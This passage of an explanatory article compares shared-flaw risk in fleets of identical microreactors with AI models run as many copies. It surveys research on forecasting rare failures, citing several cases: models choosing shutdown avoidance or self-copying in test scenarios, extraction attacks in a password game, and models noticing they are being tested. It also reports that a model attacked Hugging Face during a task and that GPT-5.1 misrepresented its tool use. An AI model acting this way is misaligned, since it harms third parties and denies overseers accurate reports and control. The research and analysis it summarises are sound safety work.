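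Some developers also want one control centre to run reactors at several sites. Wishart and colleagues say that this has no precedent or regulatory approval, and that analysts need new ways to model how one crew's mistakes could affect several reactors. The control room is already a weak point at plants with many modules. NRC staff looked for places in the NuScale design where one fire could affect the backup safety equipment of several modules, and found only the control room.

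Losing contact with the control centre should not cause an accident in a reactor that can cool itself without operators. A wrong command is more dangerous, because a confused crew, a faulty software update or an attacker could send it to every reactor at once. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the centre shut a reactor down but not override its automatic protection, and by updating the software on only a few reactors at a time.

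### What a large fleet can learn

The main argument for identical reactors is that experience with one applies to all the others. Suppose the hidden flaw in the worked example causes a warning, such as a valve that sticks during a test, 100 times as often as it causes an accident. The 1,000 flawed reactors would then produce about 100 warnings a year. The chance of an accident before the first warning would be about 1%, whatever the size of the fleet.

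But people need time to notice a pattern, find its cause and act on it. If that takes six months, the flawed fleet will have an average of 0.5 accidents in the meantime, with a 39% chance of at least one. A fleet of ten would average 0.005 accidents. The first warning comes within days in the larger fleet instead of after a year, but each month of delay exposes a hundred times as many reactors. The regulator therefore has to react faster as the fleet grows.

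The French response shows how a single owner can deal with a shared flaw. EDF developed an ultrasonic method for measuring the depth of the cracks and began using it throughout the fleet. According to ASN, laboratories examined more than 110 samples from welds that EDF had cut out. EDF told investors that it replaced pipes at ten reactors in 2022 and planned to do the same at six more in 2023. The work included preventive replacement on P'4 reactors. EDF could also use what it learned in its next reactor design, the EPR2, because it had not yet ordered the pipes when Simon spoke in 2024. ASNR still expects standardisation to create a "virtuous circle" for safety in new reactors, provided that manufacturers keep control of quality.

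With 56 different designs, EDF would have had to do much of this work 56 times. Regulators can also review a standard design more thoroughly, because they have to do it only once.

Experience is less useful for finding flaws that appear only in an accident. A valve might open every time in a test and then stick in hot steam. Ordinary inspections can also miss flaws outside the places they cover. Simon acknowledged that the standard ten-yearly inspections did not cover some parts of the French piping well.

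### Stopping a fleet

In the worked example, shutting down every reactor after the first accident would reduce the expected number of accidents caused by a real flaw from ten to one. American law already requires owners and suppliers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and it allows the NRC to order reactors to shut down immediately, as the agency did in 1979.

A fleet of microreactors would be harder to shut down than the French fleet, because EDF could decide for all its reactors at once, while hundreds of microreactors might have hundreds of owners and more than one regulator. The Energy Department authorises the tests of the first Kaleidos in Idaho, the Army will regulate units on its bases, and units for commercial customers such as Equinix need NRC licences. If one of these agencies found a flaw, its order would not bind the reactors under the other two.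 The three would need an agreement to share defect reports promptly and to decide together when to shut down all reactors of the same design.

If a shared flaw shut down their reactors, customers would also need another source of power. In 2013, France's nuclear regulator, ASN, warned that the country needed enough spare electricity to cope with a flaw affecting several reactors. A remote mine or military base has no grid, and a regulator may hesitate to shut down its only source of heat in winter. Requiring backup generators would make it easier to order a shutdown, but would reduce the savings that persuaded customers to buy a reactor.

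### Building slowly at first

A stop order helps only after somebody has found the flaw. Limiting early production also reduces the harm from flaws that give no warning. Suppose a factory makes 100 flawed units a year, each with an accident frequency of 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Over the first five years, the units would run for about 1,250 reactor-years, and the expected number of accidents would be 1.25. If the factory made ten units a year, the expected number would be 0.125.

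The regulator could raise the limit once inspectors had taken apart the first returned units and found nothing unexpected. But a factory designed for hundreds of units a year would lose money making ten, and the reactors might never become cheap enough to sell. A limit that applied only until the first few dozen units had returned would be easier to justify than a permanent one.

### Using several designs

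A country could also divide the fleet among several designs. The table assumes that each design has its own 1% chance of the flaw.

| Fleet of 1,000 units | Chance that at least one design has the flaw | Accidents in ten years from one flawed design |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 1% | 10 |
| Four designs, 250 units each | 3.9% | 2.5 |
| Ten designs, 100 units each | 9.6% | 1 |

The average number of accidents is the same in all three cases, but the worst case becomes milder, and a stop order affects fewer customers. The comparison overstates the benefit of diversity, though, because it assumes that each of ten designs would be as good as a single design. If reviewers had less time for each design and the chance of a flaw rose to 2%, the average number of accidents would double. Ten designs might also share a flaw if they used fuel or valves from the same supplier.

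A few designs, each with enough units for its owners to learn from operating them, seem better than one design or ten. The Army's choice of five companies for the Janus program already provides some diversity. A regulator could get part of the benefit of diversity more cheaply by requiring two different kinds of valve within one design.

### The NRC's plans for identical microreactors

The NRC staff paper *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactors*, which predates the proposed Part 57, describes how the staff would handle large numbers of identical reactors. They want to encourage "maximal" standardisation, in which the NRC approves a complete design suited to most American sites and buyers do not change it. Later reviews would check mainly whether the site is suitable. The staff would also inspect the construction of later units less as they and the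 industry gained experience.

The plan doesn't limit how many reactors can be built early on, require different designs or set out a special procedure for stopping a fleet. The NRC would keep its general powers, but the plan would make flaws harder to correct in one respect, because the Commission can generally impose changes on a certified design only through a formal rulemaking and on specific grounds. Developers have asked for freedom to improve their designs as they gain experience, but each change would make the next application slower to review.

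Inspecting later units less makes sense if they are identical to the first. However, the deepest French cracks were in welds that workers had repaired, so those welds differed from the same welds in other reactors. If a factory reported every repair, inspectors could use the reports to choose which later units to examine.

The NRC staff also proposed approving operating programs, such as maintenance, operator training and weld inspection, once for each reactor design, according to *Standardization of Operational Programs for Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactors*. If an approved inspection program left out a particular weld, no owner following it would examine that weld.

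The French regulator has dealt with this problem by making EDF inspect a small sample of the welds that are not expected to crack, to check whether that expectation is right. The NRC could require the same of a microreactor fleet by having inspectors choose a few units at random each year and examine parts that the standard program leaves out. In a fleet of 1,000, inspecting 20 units each year would give an 88% chance of finding, in any one year, a defect that affects one unit in ten, and would interrupt service to only 2% of customers.

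## The same question for AI systems run as many copies

An AI model is also a single design that runs as many units. Its developer trains it once, and computers can then run thousands of identical copies at the same time. By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI. Companies also ran models as agents that carried out computer tasks with little supervision, sometimes in teams of hundreds.

The fleet formula works for AI if tasks take the place of reactor-years. Suppose a model causes a severe failure once in 10 million tasks, and its copies perform a billion tasks a day:

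10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100 severe failures a day

A budget of one severe failure a year would require a rate of

1 ÷ (365 × 10⁹) = 2.7×10⁻¹² per task

which is about 36,000 times lower. The failure rate is illustrative, but the volume is realistic. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, already handled billions of queries a day in early 2025, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

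### Forecasting failures too rare for tests

Developers test a model on far fewer tasks than its users will give it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that wrongly complies with one harmful request in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the problem, but ten billion prompts after release would produce about 100 failures.

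A test with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, by the same rule that applies to accident-free reactor operation. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. This puts the rate below about 1 in 900, with 95% confidence. At a billion tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean about a million cases a day.

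#### Extending a line from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have a way to learn more from a test that produces no failures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of the harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, they can calculate this probability from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear.

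They found that if the probability for the most dangerous question is written as 10⁻ˣ, x shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In the illustrative table, the first two rows are measurements, and the others are forecasts that multiply x by 0.75 at each tenfold step.

| Number of questions | x for the most dangerous one | Its chance of producing the harmful answer |
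|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 |

The pattern comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods. The researchers give each question a score, −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in nearly a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make forecasts. With so few points, chance can change the forecast considerably. If the worst of the 1,000 questions in the table had an elicitation probability of 1 in 3 million instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about eight times lower.

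To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used between 100 and 1,000 of the questions to forecast the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by far more. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

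The researchers also tested how a model answered multiple-choice scenarios about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that a business might give the model and forecast how often those instructions would lead it to choose the bad option. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

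The method predicted events that the test didn't contain well, but the researchers never checked a forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond the size of the test, and going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a factor of a million. They also assumed that users after release would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that nobody would adapt their questions to the model.

#### When the test lacks a kind of input

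Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on real user prompts that contained toxic language and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

One likely reason is that a test can contain no examples of a rare kind of prompt. The researchers showed this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but about 1 in 300 was an attack that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The model's performance on the ordinary attempts was a poor predictor of its performance on the optimised ones. A reactor risk assessment has the same weakness when analysts leave an accident off their list.

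The researchers changed the model instead of the forecast. They trained it to keep its most dangerous responses close to the forecast line, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. This is like choosing a reactor design partly because engineers can analyse it reliably. A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, and the original version leaked the password in 388 while the trained version leaked it in none. But their models were small, and the method can prepare a model only for the kinds of input that the trainers know about.

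#### Making failures common on purpose

Reichherzer and colleagues take the change that safety training makes to a model's word probabilities, reverse it, and exaggerate the reversal until the model fails often. They count the failures, calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as they reduce the exaggeration, and extend that trend to estimate the real model's failure rate.

In one test, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the code's running time could reveal part of the secret. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contain no failure, and measuring the failure rate directly takes a few hundred thousand runs. The new method can estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 checked runs. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts.

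*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, uses a related method that blends a model with a less safe variant. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), repeatedly shifts testing effort towards half-finished replies that look likely to end in failure, and needs no second model.

All three methods need a definition of the failure in advance. They also have not yet reached the rates that a strict fleet budget would require, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 10,000 failures a day at a billion tasks a day.

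#### Replaying real conversations

To avoid guessing what users will ask, researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations across several models. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before its release. Across all the models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

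OpenAI says the method cannot measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen nearly 5,000 times a day. The company therefore still relies on deliberate attacks by testers to find rarer failures. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often users will cause it.

Replaying conversations also helps because an AI model, unlike a reactor valve, may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the tasks in some conventional tests.

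### Errors that copies and models share

Every copy of a model has the same flaws because every copy is the same file. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, it has that chance in every copy, but the copies won't all fail together because each generates its answer separately. A question that nearly always produces the harmful answer will do so in nearly every copy at once.

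A country can limit the damage from a shared reactor flaw by using several designs. The equivalent for AI is to use models from several developers, but those models share some errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

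Models from the same company agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using models from different companies may therefore protect users less as models improve.

Exam questions probably exaggerate the problem, because many wrong options are meant to tempt people, and human candidates would also tend to pick the same ones. Two models that agree on a wrong exam answer also won't necessarily share a severe failure. But the overlap does weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work, just as a shared defect weakens a backup valve. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

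Taking a vote among models has the same drawback. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Shared judgements can also harm people in ways that an error rate doesn't reveal. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, the chance that all 20 would reject the same applicant would be

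0.75²⁰ = 0.3%

When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied group, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them were presumably a poor match for the job, but for the others, applying to 20 firms amounted to only a few independent chances.

### How AI risk limits treat the number of copies

Nuclear and aviation regulators limit accidents per unit of use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. British regulators consider a risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

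In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached one of these thresholds, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation depends on what the model can do, so it would be the same however many copies OpenAI ran.

Other developers' thresholds differ. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could rise with the number of users. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without setting a threshold.

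Anterola and colleagues propose translating all such thresholds into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubles the attempts and triples the success rate, the total rises to $600 million, of which $500 million is due to the model.

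This is close to a fleet budget, because the number of attempts grows with the number of people and copies. The researchers adjust for how a company releases a model. Access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less than 1, and publishing the model for anyone to download can count as more than 1. Under their central assumptions, keeping the added harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. The calculation is more useful for identifying what developers need to measure than for setting a limit.

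Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a different measure. They require developers to manage catastrophic risks, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts property damage per incident, not per year. A thousand incidents costing $10 million each would cause $10 billion in damage, but none would meet the legal definition.

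| Limit | What it measures | Effect of running more copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber thresholds | What a model can do | None |
| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Added expected harm | Can bring a model over the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a single incident | None, unless the copies cause one incident together |
| Anterola and colleagues' proposal | Added expected harm per year | Raises the total |
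| NRC's core damage target | Accidents per reactor-year | None |

Developers also often judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If ten models in a row are each 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

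Several authors want AI regulators to learn from nuclear practice. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), work that applies domestic nuclear safety practice to AI is relatively new. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions the numerical risk thresholds that nuclear regulators set. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI promoters have replaced limits accepted by society with the logic of an arms race. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the board of a single large AI project set acceptable risk levels, and gives the NRC's figure of one core melt in 10,000 years as a model. It presents the figure as a requirement for reactor designs, although the NRC has used it as a benchmark.

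These works borrow the idea of a numerical limit but do not address whether the limit should tighten as the number of copies grows. Ziosi and colleagues come closest, listing the build-up of risk across the whole AI industry as an open problem.

### Where AI copies differ from reactors

The main argument for a fixed reactor target is that a reactor a thousand miles away adds nothing to a person's risk. Distance doesn't protect people from AI in the same way, because an agent can send a fraudulent message or attack a computer anywhere in the world. Each additional copy can therefore add to everyone's risk.

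The number of copies of an AI model can also grow much faster than the number of reactors. A factory needs years to build a thousand reactors, but a company can switch its customers to a new model in hours. Developers can release a model gradually, as a regulator might limit early reactor production, but the early stage must last long enough to reveal rare failures. Suppose a company first sends the new model 1 million of its 1 billion daily tasks. A failure that happens once in 10 million tasks would occur on average once every ten days, so a week's trial would have about a 50% chance of missing it. After full release, the failure would occur about 100 times a day.

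A microreactor can't release more radioactive material than it holds, but an AI model has no such physical limit. The harm one copy can do depends on what it can reach, so developers can limit the harm by restricting access. A copy that can only answer questions is less dangerous than one with access to a company's bank account. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly from the network after one of its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. But these barriers are software, and a model like Astra can find flaws in software.

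Millions of users can also search for an AI model's failures on purpose. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a person who automates 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. That person can then publish the wording that worked best, and a rare failure may become common within days. Failure rates from ordinary use don't account for deliberate attempts like these. Nuclear regulators also treat sabotage separately from accidents, but few people have the opportunity to sabotage a reactor.

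Copies can also affect one another. Reactors at different sites do not interact, so the harm from a fleet is the sum of separate accidents. In a team of agents, hundreds of other copies can build on one copy's mistake. If 10,000 copies trade shares for different customers and all react to the same false report, together they could cause a market crash that no single copy could cause.

#### Stopping and correcting every copy

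AI has one large advantage over reactors: a developer can stop or change every copy on its own servers at once. Stopping a thousand microreactors would take the cooperation of many owners and perhaps three regulators. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused its internal work with Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also said its new monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. At 100 severe failures a day, about two would happen in that time, and the total would depend on how quickly staff then acted.

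A developer has no such control over a model it has published for download. Anyone can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Removing a flaw from every copy may be as hard as removing one from a thousand reactors with different owners, or harder, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

Billions of runs also provide far more evidence about failure rates than reactor operation ever will. At a billion tasks a day, ten days without a failure would show that the rate is below 3×10⁻¹⁰ per task, provided that someone would have noticed a failure.

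The advantage is smaller for a limit on the total number of failures. As with reactors, confirming a limit of one failure a year takes three failure-free years, however many copies are running. Models don't stay in service that long. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, and each new version can bring new flaws. GPT-5.1, for example, used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A reactor approved today may run for 40 years and slowly build up a record, but an AI model is usually replaced before its record could show that severe failures are rare enough.
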